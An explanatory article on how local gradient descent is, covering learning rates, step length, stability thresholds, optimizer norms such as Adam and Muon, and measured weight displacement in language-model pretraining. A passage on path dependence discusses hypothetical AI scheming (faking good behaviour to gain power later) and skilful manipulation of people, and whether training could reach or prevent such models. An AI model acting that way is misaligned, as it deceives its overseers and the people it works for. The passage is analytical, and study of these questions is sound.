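# How local is gradient descent? Learning rate, distance travelled and the solutions training can reach

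## What does it mean to call gradient descent local?

Gradient descent is a method for finding low values of a function by repeatedly moving against its slope. Augustin-Louis Cauchy suggested it in 1847. Variants of it now train almost every neural network, including language models that, according to the textbook section *4.8 Optimization*, have more than 10¹² adjustable numbers. Researchers often call the method local, and many people take this to mean that training stays near its starting point. Whether that follows depends partly on the learning rate, which scales each move, and partly on the meaning of "local", which people use for at least four different claims.

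### Weights, loss and slope

A neural network computes its output from its input and a long list of numbers, its parameters or weights. We write w for this list and N for its length. The N numbers in w mark a point in a space of N dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. Each point in this space is one complete setting of the weights, and changing the weights means moving to another point.

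The loss, L(w), is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data with the weights w. It might be the average squared gap between the network's predictions and the right answers. We can picture the loss as a height above each point w, which gives a surface with hills and valleys called the loss landscape. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) defines it as the graph of the loss over the weights. Drawings of the landscape show a two-dimensional slice because the whole has too many dimensions to draw.

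The gradient, ∇L(w), is a list of N slopes, one for each weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight increases and the others stay fixed. Read as an arrow, it points in the direction of steepest ascent. Gradient descent moves the opposite way:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The factor η is the learning rate. *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?* (Whitelam, 2026) uses the loss x² + 3y² as a test case. At the point (1, 1), the loss is 4 and the gradient is (2, 6). With η = 0.1, the next point is (0.8, 0.4), and the loss falls to 1.12.

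The length of a step is the learning rate η times the length of the gradient, so the same η produces longer steps where the loss is steeper. *4.8 Optimization* points out that multiplying the loss by ten and dividing the learning rate by ten leaves the behaviour of gradient descent unchanged.

Calculating the gradient over all the training data takes a lot of computation, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it at each step from a new, small random batch of examples. The estimate is right on average but noisy. Popular optimizers such as Adam also rescale the gradient separately for each weight before multiplying it by η.

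Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes from place to place. The companion site to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025) begins with the parabola ½Sx², whose slope at x is Sx and whose curvature is S everywhere. With N weights, describing the curvature takes an N-by-N table of second derivatives, called the Hessian. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j moves. The Hessian's eigenvalues are the curvatures along N perpendicular directions, and the largest is called the sharpness. For x² + 3y², the eigenvalues are 2 and 6, so the sharpness is 6. In a trained neural network, a few eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero, so the landscape curves sharply in a few directions and very little in most others. Whitelam cites measurements in which the k-th largest eigenvalue shrinks roughly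 as k⁻ᵃ, with a between about 0.8 and 1.3.

Much of the discussion of locality relies on an idealisation called gradient flow. As the learning rate η shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to match, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve that obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). Along this curve the loss changes at the rate −‖∇L(w)‖², which is never positive, so the loss can only fall or stay constant. Gradient descent with the learning rates used in practice doesn't have this guarantee.

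### Four claims in one word

| Claim | What it asserts | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Each update uses only the slope at the current point | The update rule itself |
| Step | Each update is short | The length η‖∇L(w)‖, against some yardstick |
| Displacement | The whole run ends near its start | The straight-line distance between the first weights and the last |
| Reach | Training cannot cross high loss, so the start fixes which solutions are available | Whether runs get past ridges, and whether ridges separate the good solutions at all |

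By definition, each step of gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current point, whatever the learning rate. SGD changes this only slightly, by using the slope of the loss on one batch. Momentum, a common addition that mixes earlier gradients into the current step, also uses slopes from points already visited, but it adds no information about places training has not been.

Whether a step is short depends on what we compare it with. We could compare it with the size of the weights, or with the distance over which the slope stays roughly the same. We need the second comparison to judge whether the slope is a good guide. It leads to a sharpness limit of 2/η, above which gradient descent on a quadratic loss oscillates with growing size.

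Displacement is also easy to confuse with path length, the sum of the lengths of all the steps. A run can follow a long path and still end near where it started. In lazy training, an extreme form of the displacement claim, the weights move so little that the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at the start.

The reach claim is about both the loss landscape and the algorithm. It assumes that good solutions lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them, and holds that training cannot get from one basin to another.

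A loss with a single weight is enough to show that the first three claims are distinct. If L(w) = |w| and training starts at w = 1000, the slope is 1 there and at every other positive w.

- With η = 1000, one step of length 1000 goes from w = 1000 to w = 0.
- With η = 0.01, 100,000 steps of length 0.01 go from w = 1000 to w = 0.

Both runs use only the slope at the current point. With η = 1000, a single step covers the whole distance, so using local information does not imply taking short steps. With η = 0.01, each step is tiny, but the total displacement is still 1000 because all the steps point in the same direction. Steps in changing directions would have partly cancelled, and the update rule alone does not determine which happens in a real network.

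Gradient descent uses only the slope at its current point, but a single step can still carry it past a whole minimum. *4.8 Optimization* runs it from x = 4.5 on a fourth-degree curve with leading term 2x⁴, whose height is 15 at exactly four points, x = 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 4.5. The curve has a deep minimum near x = 3.8, at a height of about 0.5, and a very shallow one near x = 1.4, at a height of almost 15, with a low hump between them near x = 1.8. The slope at the start is 48, so a learning rate of 0.05 gives a first step of 2.4. That step passes over the deep minimum and lands at x = 2.1, and the run then works its way back to the deep minimum and settles there. With a learning rate of 0.065, the first step lands at x = 1.38, in the shallow minimum, where the slope is almost zero and the run stays.

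The hump is slightly higher than the starting point (15.16 against 15.00), so gradient flow from the same start could never have crossed it. Ordinary gradient descent crossed it in a single step, though the result was worse. This one-dimensional example is no evidence about what large networks do, but it does show that a method that uses only the local slope can still get past a ridge, and that whether it does can depend on the learning rate.

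Displacement, the distance between a run's start and end, also doesn't determine reach. A run could follow a long, winding valley and finish far from its start without leaving the region accessible from that start. It could also leave that region by jumping over a narrow ridge and stop just beyond it.

### Local search and random search

Computer science has an older and more precise use of the word "local". Local search is a family of methods for problems such as finding the shortest tour through a set of cities. The programmer defines which candidate solutions count as neighbours. For example, two tours might be neighbours if exchanging two connections in one produces the other. The algorithm starts from some tour, evaluates neighbours, moves to a better one and repeats. Hill climbing, the simplest version, stops when no neighbour is better. The tour it has reached is a local optimum, and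 a far better one may exist elsewhere.

Usage differs on whether gradient descent counts as local search. *4.8 Optimization* treats it as local search adapted to continuous variables, with "a step downhill" as the successor of the current point. Other reference works keep the two apart, with good reason. Local search compares candidates, whereas gradient descent computes the slope at the current point and moves to the one new point it gives, without checking whether the loss there is lower. Hill climbing on a fixed problem therefore never makes things worse, but gradient descent can, as the step onto the wrong side of the hump might have done if the curve had been slightly different. The neighbourhood in local search is also a fixed part of the problem's definition, while the length of a gradient descent step depends on η and the steepness of the loss.

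Random search with small steps can follow the gradient on average without ever computing it. Whitelam analyses a simple genetic algorithm that makes M copies of the current weights (the parent), adds a little random noise of size σ to every weight of every copy, and keeps the copy with the lowest loss, or the parent if no copy beats it. Each random change has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. For small changes, the loss depends, to a first approximation, only on the part along the gradient, so the winning copy tends to be one that happened to move downhill. The sideways parts don't affect which copy wins, and over many runs they average to zero. The average step therefore points straight down the gradient, and its length depends on σ and M but not on how steep the slope is. Whitelam checked this on a network with 241 weights fitting a sine curve at ten points. The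 average loss of 480 runs followed the prediction until the gradient became too small relative to the curvature and the size of the mutations.

The sideways noise does slow the search. For M = 1, Whitelam estimates the slowdown as 2π times the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The standard expectation was a slowdown proportional to N, which would make random search hopeless for networks. If all curvatures are equal, a million weights give a slowdown of about six million by Whitelam's formula. If the eigenvalues shrink as k⁻¹·³, it is about 24. He describes this as a scaling argument, since it assumes a fixed Hessian with only positive eigenvalues, which real networks need not have. Still, it suggests that gradient descent and small random mutations differ mostly in efficiency and are local in much the same sense.

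*Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) derives a similar result for a related mutate-and-select method, but adds that the converse fails because random search can also propose large moves and test where they land, which gradient descent cannot do. The post *gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* gives an example where this difference matters. Suppose a network contains two identical modules, and a later part of it produces garbage whenever their outputs disagree. Random mutations almost never change both modules in the same way, so nearly every mutation that touches them ruins the network, and selection keeps the modules as they are. Gradient descent can change both together. At the exact point where the modules agree, the direction of steepest descent keeps them in agreement, and the sharp rise in loss right beside that point does not affect the gradient there.

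This is consistent with Whitelam's result, although it appears to contradict it. Suppose the loss includes a penalty K(a − b)² for any mismatch between a weight a and its copy b. Where a = b, the slope of the penalty is zero however large K is, so gradient descent proceeds as if the penalty were absent. A mutation of finite size makes a and b differ and so incurs the penalty. Whitelam's equivalence requires σ to be much smaller than the slope divided by the largest curvature. A large K makes that curvature very large, so mutations would have to be very small to follow the gradient. This is probably the clearest example of what local information means, because a gradient gives the exact slope at one point but doesn't show how the loss changes a short distance away.

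### Why the local view seems natural

Teachers usually compare gradient descent to a walker coming down a mountain in thick fog, who can feel only the slope underfoot. The walker may well end up in a hollow halfway down. The course text *Foundations of Deep Learning* calls gradient descent and its relatives "local, greedy, first-order algorithms", where "greedy" means that they take the immediate improvement and "first-order" that they use slopes but not curvature. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* says that gradient descent can get stuck in minima that are not the lowest, or at saddle points, where the ground is level but falls away in some directions.

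Experience from other fields supports the worry. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) says that one would never think of folding proteins by gradient descent, because that landscape has so many bad local minima, and calls it amazing that the same simple method works for neural networks. This success could mean that networks have easier landscapes or that training is less confined than the fog picture implies, but the success alone doesn't show which. The picture may also be a poor guide to gradient descent in practice. According to *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, traditional analyses fail to capture how the method typically behaves in deep learning.

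The conclusions people draw from locality mostly depend on reach, meaning which models training can get to. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, asks whether training could turn an AI system into a schemer, one that fakes good behaviour in order to gain power later. One of his objections is that SGD cannot "hop" to a scheming model that would earn more reward. It has to get there through tiny changes that each increase the reward, and such a route may not exist. This objection combines the information claim with small steps to draw a conclusion about reach. Carlsmith calls it relatively strong against some stories about scheming, but does not rule out that SGD could "find a way" in a space with enough dimensions.

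Some people extend this reasoning to abilities. They argue that if every ability varies continuously with the weights, a model that manipulates people skilfully must first have done so clumsily, and that punishing clumsy manipulation during training might prevent the skilful kind from developing. But a continuous function can rise very steeply, so the clumsy stage could be too brief for anyone to notice.

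Reach also matters in discussions of path dependence, the sensitivity of a model's final behaviour to the details and order of its training. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* describes two hypothetical ways a language model might store the fact that apples are red, each at the bottom of its own loss valley. Further training undoes a small shift in the weights towards the other valley, but a shift large enough to cross the ridge is permanent. If training works like this, what a model learns early limits what it can become, and checks halfway through training are informative about the finished model. The post leaves open whether training does work like this. One reason it gives for doubt is that many low-loss paths may connect solutions that seem dissimilar.

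Displacement matters more for a different expectation, that a small amount of further training leaves a model much as it was. People who expect this usually assume that a small change in the weights means a small change in behaviour, which is an additional assumption. The step claim alone supports few conclusions about finished models, but the reach argument depends heavily on it, because only gradient flow is strictly unable to increase the loss. Even for gradient flow, this limits which solutions training can reach only if regions of higher loss separate them.

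## How far does one step go, and when does the slope predict its effect?

The slope at a point is a good guide to a step if it stays roughly the same along that step. The Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function near a point, shows how much a change in slope matters. If the weights change from w to w + Δw, the loss changes by approximately

∇L(w)·Δw + ½ Δwᵀ H Δw

where H is the Hessian. The first term multiplies the slope along each weight by the change in that weight and adds up the results. It would be the whole answer if the slope never changed. The second term corrects for curvature. For a gradient descent step, Δw = −η∇L, the slope predicts a fall of η‖∇L‖², and curvature takes back ½η²c‖∇L‖², where c is the curvature in the direction of the step. Halving the learning rate halves the predicted fall but cuts the correction to a quarter, so the slope becomes a better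 guide as η shrinks.

For the earlier step on the loss x² + 3y², from (1, 1) with η = 0.1, ‖∇L‖² is 40, so the slope predicts that the loss will fall by 4, from 4 to zero. The loss after the step is actually 1.12, and the curvature term, with c = 5.6, accounts for all of the difference.

### The descent lemma

The expansion is only approximate for a general loss, but a limit on the curvature turns it into a guarantee. Suppose that the gradient never changes by more than K times the distance moved, which means that no curvature anywhere is larger than K. Garrigos and Gower (2023), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, give a short proof of what follows from this. Consider the straight line from w to w + Δw. A fraction t of the way along it, the gradient differs from its starting value by at most Kt‖Δw‖, so the rate at which the loss changes with t exceeds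 its starting value by at most Kt‖Δw‖². Adding up this excess from t = 0 to t = 1 gives at most ½K‖Δw‖². The new loss is therefore at most

L(w) + ∇L(w)·Δw + (K/2)‖Δw‖²

and substituting Δw = −η∇L(w) gives the descent lemma:

L(w − η∇L(w)) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − ηK/2)‖∇L(w)‖²

If η is below 2/K, the bracket is positive and every step lowers the loss, unless the gradient is already zero. The guarantee is strongest at η = 1/K, where the loss falls by at least half of what the slope predicts. The lemma also covers landscapes with many hills and valleys, because the proof doesn't require a single bowl. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) points out that if the loss has a lower limit, the gradient must eventually become small, because otherwise the guaranteed falls would eventually take the loss below that limit. The lemma doesn't determine where this happens, so a run that satisfies it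 can still end in a poor minimum.

K is a worst case over all possible weights, and for a neural network it may be enormous or not exist. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026) replace K with D, an average of the curvature along the step that training actually takes. With D, the inequality becomes an equation, and the loss falls exactly when D is below 2/η. This is almost true by definition, and we can calculate D only after taking the step, but it is still useful for judging that step.

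When gradient descent jumped from x = 4.5 over a deep minimum of the fourth-degree curve and into a shallow one, the loss went down, but the slope was useless for predicting how much. The starting slope was 48 and the learning rate 0.065, so the slope predicted a fall of about 150 from a height of 15. The actual fall was 0.04, because the average curvature along the step was 30.76, just under the limit of 2/η = 30.77 at which the loss would not have fallen at all.

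### The learning rate as a measure of trust

Gradient descent also has an exact description as a small optimization problem. At each step, it chooses the Δw that minimises

L(w) + ∇L(w)·Δw + ‖Δw‖²/(2η)

The first two terms are the linear approximation of the loss, and minimising them alone would mean moving downhill forever. The last term penalises distance. Setting the derivative with respect to Δw to zero gives ∇L(w) + Δw/η = 0, so Δw = −η∇L(w), the ordinary update. A larger learning rate weakens the penalty, so the step relies on the slope over a longer distance.

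The penalty has the same form as the curvature term in the descent lemma, with 1/η in place of K. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024) stress in *Old Optimizer, New Norm* that the user chooses 1/η in advance, without measuring the Hessian. The learning rate is in effect a guess about curvature, and η = 0.01 corresponds to a guess of 100. If the guess is at least K, each step minimises an upper bound on the true loss. If it is between K/2 and K, the approximation can underestimate the true loss, but the loss still falls. Below K/2, the loss is no longer guaranteed to fall.

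Under a penalty on distance, a steep enough slope can still produce a step of any length. Trust-region methods set a maximum length. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam--SGD Gap* (2026) analyses one that minimises the linear approximation over all moves of length η or less. The approximation keeps falling the further the step goes downhill, so the step has length η however steep or shallow the slope is. Ordinary gradient descent takes shorter steps as it approaches a minimum because the gradient shrinks, but a method with fixed-length steps keeps overshooting unless η is lowered.

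### The threshold 2/η on a quadratic

A parabola shows what happens on either side of the limit. Let L(x) = ½Sx² with curvature S = 10. The slope at x is 10x, so each step replaces x with x − 10ηx, or (1 − 10η)x.

| Learning rate η | Each step multiplies x by | Each step multiplies the loss by | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.25 | Approaches the minimum from one side |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 | Reaches the minimum in one step |
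| 0.15 | −0.5 | 0.25 | Jumps across the minimum, closer each time |
| 0.20 | −1 | 1 | Jumps back and forth forever |
| 0.21 | −1.1 | 1.21 | Jumps across, further out each time |

Learning rates of 0.05 and 0.15 give identical progress, although the slope predicts a fall three times as large for 0.15. At 0.21, the run diverges, and after 50 steps x is about 117 times as far from the minimum as it was at the start. Gradient descent converges on a parabola when 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so S must be below 2/η, the stability threshold. The descent lemma gives the same limit as a sufficient condition, and on a parabola it is also necessary.

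With more weights, the curvature differs by direction. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss behaves like a separate one-weight run along each eigenvector of the Hessian. The website for *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* explains that a single eigenvalue above 2/η makes the run oscillate with growing amplitude along the corresponding eigenvector, even if it converges along all the others.

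Steps along flat directions can be too small. If we add a second weight with curvature 0.01 to the example and use η = 0.15, the distance to the minimum halves at every step along the first weight but takes about 460 steps to halve along the second. Raising the learning rate above 0.2 to speed up the second weight would make the first diverge. In neural networks, the few steep directions similarly keep the learning rate far too low for the many flat ones. The analogy is limited because a network's curvature changes as its weights move, and real networks often exceed the threshold without diverging.

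### From the learning rate to the length of a step

Even at a constant learning rate η, plain gradient descent takes longer steps where the gradient is larger, and most practical training adds other rules that also change the step length.

In the classical form of momentum, the optimizer multiplies its previous step by a constant β, often 0.9, and adds the new gradient step. If the gradient stays the same, the steps grow to 1/(1 − β) times their original length, which is ten times for β = 0.9. If the gradient changes sign at every step, the contributions partly cancel and the steps shrink to about half. Momentum therefore speeds up travel along steady slopes and damps oscillation across steep ones. On a quadratic, it raises the stability threshold from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Some implementations average past gradients instead of summing them, which removes the tenfold growth,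 so the same η can produce very different steps in two programs.

Gradient clipping scales the gradient down to a chosen length whenever ‖∇L‖ exceeds that length, without changing its direction. With a clipping value of 1, no plain SGD step can be longer than η. Warm-up starts with a very small learning rate and raises it over the first part of training. In the quadratic picture, this helps if the sharpness starts high and falls later. Prodigy, an optimizer designed to need no tuning, warms up its step size automatically, as Bernstein and Newhouse describe.

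Developers usually train language models with Adam or a close variant. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) lists the settings for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model: Adam with averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.95, gradient clipping at 1.0, and a learning rate that declines along a cosine curve to a tenth of its maximum.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of its squared gradient, and changes the weight by −ηm/√v. When a weight's gradient has been steady for a while, m/√v is close to 1 or −1, so the weight moves by about η whether the gradient is large or tiny. When the gradient keeps changing sign, m is small and the weight moves less. Kingma and Ba, who introduced the optimizer in *Adam* (2014), compare this approximate limit of η per step to a trust region around each weight's current value. A weight can exceed the limit when its gradient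 has been zero for a long time and then becomes large. It then moves by about 3.2η with averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.999, but only 0.45η with GPT-3's constants.

Clipping affects Adam differently from SGD. Adam's step is proportional to m/√v, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. Multiplying every gradient by the same number leaves this ratio almost unchanged, so clipping that did so would barely shorten Adam's steps. Clipping mainly stops one unusual batch from dominating the averages.

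These tiny changes add up to a long step in a large model. If each of N weights moves by η, the straight-line length of the step is η√N. For a billion weights and η = 0.0003, the length is about 9.5. If a typical weight has size 0.02, the weight vector w has length about 632, so one step is about 1.5% as long.

This is probably too high for most steps, because real gradients are noisy. The documentation of PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, includes a rule for matching another optimizer's steps to those of AdamW, the most common variant of Adam. The rule implies a typical change of about 0.2η per weight. The step would then have a length of 1.9, or 0.3% of the length of w. Under either estimate, no single weight moves by more than about 0.0003, which is tiny compared with the length of the whole step.

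### Why straight-line distance can mislead

Neither of these measures is enough to tell how much a step changes what the network does. Most weights are entries in matrices. A layer with weight matrix W receives a list of numbers h from the previous layer, computes Wh, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function. Changing W by ΔW adds (ΔW)h to Wh, so the effect depends on how ΔW acts on the inputs the layer actually receives.

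Two steps of the same straight-line length can have very different effects on a layer's output. The Frobenius norm of a matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is its ordinary straight-line length. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Suppose we change every entry of a 1000-by-1000 weight matrix by either +η or −η. The Frobenius norm of the change is 1000η whatever the signs. If we choose the signs at random, the spectral norm is only about 63η, because the changes mostly cancel when they act on a vector. If every row of the change has the same signs, the changes reinforce one another for some inputs and the spectral norm is 1000η, so the step can affect the layer's output almost 16 times as strongly.

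Gradients tend to change the entries of W in a coordinated way. For a single training example, the gradient for the entry in row i and column j is the slope of the loss with respect to output i, multiplied by entry j of the input h. Every row of the update is therefore a multiple of h, so the update has rank one. It multiplies the length of h by the largest factor it can apply to any vector. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, build their analysis on this alignment between updates and inputs.

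A random n-by-n starting matrix and a rank-one update can both have spectral norms of about 1, but the starting matrix then has a Frobenius norm of about √n, while the update's is about 1. For n = 10,000, the update's Frobenius norm is about 1% of the starting matrix's, yet for an input aligned with the update, the output changes by an amount of the same order as the original output. A random change with the same Frobenius norm would change the output by only about 1% of the input's length. So the common statement that the weights of wide networks hardly move can be true for individual entries but false for the spectral norm.

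Yang and colleagues turn this into a rule for how large the weights and updates should be. For a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs, the spectral condition is

‖W‖ ∝ √(n_out/n_in) and ‖ΔW‖ ∝ √(n_out/n_in)

where both norms are spectral and the constants of proportionality don't depend on the width. The reasoning is short. If the numbers that a layer receives have a typical size of 1, their list has length √n_in, and if its outputs are also to have a typical size of 1, their list must have length √n_out. The matrix must therefore change lengths by a factor of √(n_out/n_in). For one step to change the outputs by a similar proportion at every width, ΔW must have the same scale. Larger updates make training blow up as the network gets wider, and smaller ones have an effect that fades away, which decides whether very wide networks can learn new features.

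A real batch contains many examples, whose rank-one updates point in different directions. To see how much this matters, Yang and colleagues measured the stable rank of the updates in small networks with 300 units per hidden layer, trained on CIFAR-10 images. Stable rank is the square of the Frobenius norm divided by the square of the spectral norm, and it roughly counts the directions in which a matrix acts strongly. It stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even for large batches, and the updates remained well aligned with the layer's inputs. The general argument assumes that updates from different examples don't cancel, and it concerns how sizes grow with width, not their exact values. The spectral norm also gives only an upper limit on the effect, because a large change in a direction that no input uses would not alter the network's behaviour.

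### Choosing a different norm

The trust penalty can use any norm in place of straight-line distance, and each choice produces a different optimizer. Bernstein and Newhouse show that the solution always separates into a direction and a length. The direction is the one in which the linear approximation falls fastest per unit of the chosen norm. The length is η times that fastest rate of fall, which is the gradient's dual norm. *TUON* (2026) proves that the descent lemma also holds, provided that we measure the curvature limit K in the same norm.

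| The penalty measures | Direction of the step | Related optimizers |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | Opposite to the gradient | SGD |
| The largest change in any one weight | Every weight moves equally far, against the sign of its slope | Adam |
| The largest spectral norm of the change in any layer | Each layer's gradient matrix with all its singular values set to 1, reversed | Shampoo, Muon |

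The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches vectors along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the spectral norm. A gradient matrix usually has a few large singular values and many small ones, so plain gradient descent moves mostly in a few directions. Setting all the singular values to 1 gives every direction the same weight without increasing the spectral norm.

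Muon, an optimizer for hidden layers that Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced, does this approximately at every step, using an average of recent gradients. The spectral norm of its update is close to η times a factor that depends only on the matrix's shape, so it doesn't grow when the gradient does. PyTorch offers three rules for setting this factor. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs, the factor is 1 under Muon's original rule, 12.8 under the rule that matches AdamW, and 0.5 under a rule that follows the spectral condition. At the same learning rate, one rule can therefore produce steps more than 25 times as long as another's.

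The spectral condition applies to both the weights and the updates, but Muon on its own controls only the updates. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) proposes a variant that keeps each weight matrix at the required spectral norm throughout training and uses a learning rate that doesn't depend on model size.

The table's entry for Adam is exact only without the running averages. *An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that full Adam also fits the framework if the norm may change at every step, either with a fixed limit on the largest weighted change in any parameter or with a penalty on a weighted straight-line distance. Since both descriptions produce exactly the same updates, the fit alone can't explain why Adam works well.

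The sharpness that should be compared with 2/η depends on the norm used to measure the step. Islamov and colleagues define a generalized sharpness, the largest curvature over all directions of length 1 in the chosen norm. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a method that moves every weight equally far. The generalized sharpness settled near 2/η, while the ordinary sharpness stayed well below it. Comparing the ordinary sharpness with 2/η would have wrongly suggested that the learning rate was far from its limit. Their values for the generalized sharpness are estimates, because computing the exact maximum for this norm is intractable in general.

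Even with the matching norm, the threshold can be less clear-cut than on an ordinary parabola. In *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, Zaika and Shumaylov (2026) studied bowl-shaped quadratic losses. With straight-line distance, or a version of it that stretches some directions, training diverges from almost every starting point once η is above the threshold. They prove that for every other norm that meets their smoothness conditions, there is a quadratic loss where, even above the threshold, training converges from a region of starting points. In one example with two weights, the first threshold is η = 4/3, but training converges from about a third of starting directions until η reaches 2. The norms behind sign descent and Muon are not smooth enough for the theorem to apply directly.

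Comparing the guarantees suggests one reason why controlling the spectral norm may help training. At the best learning rate, the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls by at least the gradient's squared dual norm divided by 2K. Moving from straight-line distance to the spectral norm increases both the squared dual norm and K, so the guaranteed fall is larger only if the squared dual norm grows by a larger factor than K. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, derive both factors for each layer. The squared dual norm grows by the square of the sum of the gradient's singular values, divided by the sum of their squares. K grows by the stable rank of the layer's inputs. If a gradient had 100 equal singular values and the inputs had a stable rank of 5, the guaranteed fall would be 20 times as large with the spectral norm. In training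 runs with small language models, they found that the inputs' stable rank stayed low throughout and the gradient's factor stayed large.

*Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) disputes this kind of explanation. It introduces an optimizer called Kaon, which replaces the gradient's singular values with random numbers, so it doesn't follow the steepest direction for any fixed norm. Kaon closely matched Muon in training small language models. Another optimizer in the paper, which deletes the largest 5% of singular values, did better than SGD but worse than Muon. This suggests that limiting the largest values is only part of what helps.

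Their results count against the idea that Muon's exact direction matters. They are weaker evidence against controlling the spectral norm, because Kaon's random values also stay below a fixed ceiling. They favour an explanation based on the learning rate. In a simplified regression model where each method took the best possible step length at every step, plain gradient descent reduced the loss more than the spectral method did. But its best step length varied widely from step to step, while the spectral method's stayed almost constant. A single learning rate therefore suited the spectral method throughout the run, but any fixed rate was often far too large or too small for plain gradient descent.

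## How far do the parameters travel over a whole run?

In a large language model, one step changes the weights by perhaps 0.3% to 1.5% of their length, and pretraining, the first stage of training, on general text, can take more than a hundred thousand steps. The weights' displacement, the straight-line distance from start to end, depends on whether those steps point the same way, because steps that cancel add only to the length of the path.

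The parabola ½Sx² with S = 10 shows how path length can differ from displacement. If training starts at x = 1 with η = 0.05, x halves at every step, and the steps of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on add up to a path length of 1. With η = 0.15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x jumps from 1 to −0.5 and then to 0.25, and the steps of 1.5, 0.75, 0.375 and so on add up to 3. The displacement is 1 in both runs. It is also 1 with η = 0.19, although the path length is 19. Researchers usually report displacement because they can calculate it from two saved copies of the weights, whereas the path length requires a record of every step.

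### Steady and random movement

Each step of SGD is −η(g + ξ), where g is the true gradient and ξ is the random error from using a small batch. Suppose g stays the same for T steps and the errors are independent, with a typical length s. The gradient parts of the steps all point the same way, so they add up to a distance of ηT‖g‖. The random parts partly cancel. On average, the squared length of their sum is the sum of their squared lengths, about Tη²s², so they move the weights by about ηs√T.

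The product τ = ηT is the time that gradient flow would take to cover the same ground. In terms of τ, the steady distance is τ‖g‖ and the random distance is s√(ητ). For example, if ‖g‖ = 1, s = 5 and τ = 10:

| Learning rate η | Steps T | Steady distance | Random distance | Displacement | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 51 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 51 |
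| 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 51 |

Dividing η by 100 divides the random distance by 10 and doesn't change the steady distance. A real gradient changes as the weights move, but the same reasoning applies to each short stretch of training. After the same τ, two runs with small learning rates are at nearly the same point and have nearly the same gradient, so they continue along nearly the same curve. When η is small, changing it therefore affects how fast the weights move but has little effect on where they end up.

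People usually compare learning rates over the same number of steps, not the same τ. Doubling η then doubles both distances, so the parameters travel further at the higher rate, but mostly because the run covers more training time. Fine-tuning often combines a low rate with few steps, which gives a small τ. The argument also assumes that η is small enough for the sharpness to stay below 2/η.

The steady distance exceeds the random distance once the number of steps T exceeds (s/‖g‖)². This takes 25 steps if the noise is five times as long as the gradient, and 10,000 if it is a hundred times as long. A run can therefore look like a random walk for thousands of steps while still making steady progress.

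### Measurements in language-model pretraining

Language models end pretraining far from where they started. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) compares the first and last weights of five models from Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained for 143,000 steps. In that time, 347 of 360 weight matrices moved farther than the length of the starting matrix. The median displacement for each model size was between 1.0 and 7.9 times the starting length.

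The matrices also changed direction. The cosine similarity of two matrices is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The median similarity between the first and last weights ranged from 0.03 to 0.47. This change was gradual. In the 160-million-parameter model, similarity to the starting weights fell at every step across ten checkpoints in 47 of 48 matrices. After 56% of training, similarity to the final weights was only about 0.80 to 0.94. A histogram of the weights would not show most of this movement, because its shape barely changed in most matrices.

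Some of the ratios are large because the starting weights were small. In the 410-million-parameter model, the matrices that produce a layer's output started with weights about 7.6 times smaller than those that receive its input. By the end of training, this difference had shrunk to a factor of about 1.2 in all five models. The same movement is a larger multiple of a smaller starting length, so weights with a ratio of 7.9 didn't necessarily move eight times as far as weights with a ratio of 1.

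Comparing the displacement with that of a random walk shows how much the steps cancel. A typical Adam step changes a weight by only about 0.2η, but momentum makes neighbouring steps similar. *Rotational Equilibrium* (Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi, 2024) adds up one gradient's contributions to later steps and gets about η per weight. D independent gradients should therefore move a weight by about η√D, while D gradients that all pointed the same way would move it by about ηD.

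Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, made this comparison for three matrices in one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a code language model trained at a constant η of 0.0003. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved by 0.65η√D early in training and 0.30η√D late in training. For D = 25,000 steps, this is about 0.031 and 0.014 per weight, whereas fully aligned gradients would have moved each weight by 7.5. The steps almost entirely cancelled out, and late in training they cancelled more than independent steps would. Wilam describes the movement as a walk confined to a region that shrinks over time.

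This result comes from one layer of one model. The steady part may still be important, because a small steady movement can produce most of the improvement in the loss while adding little to the distance.

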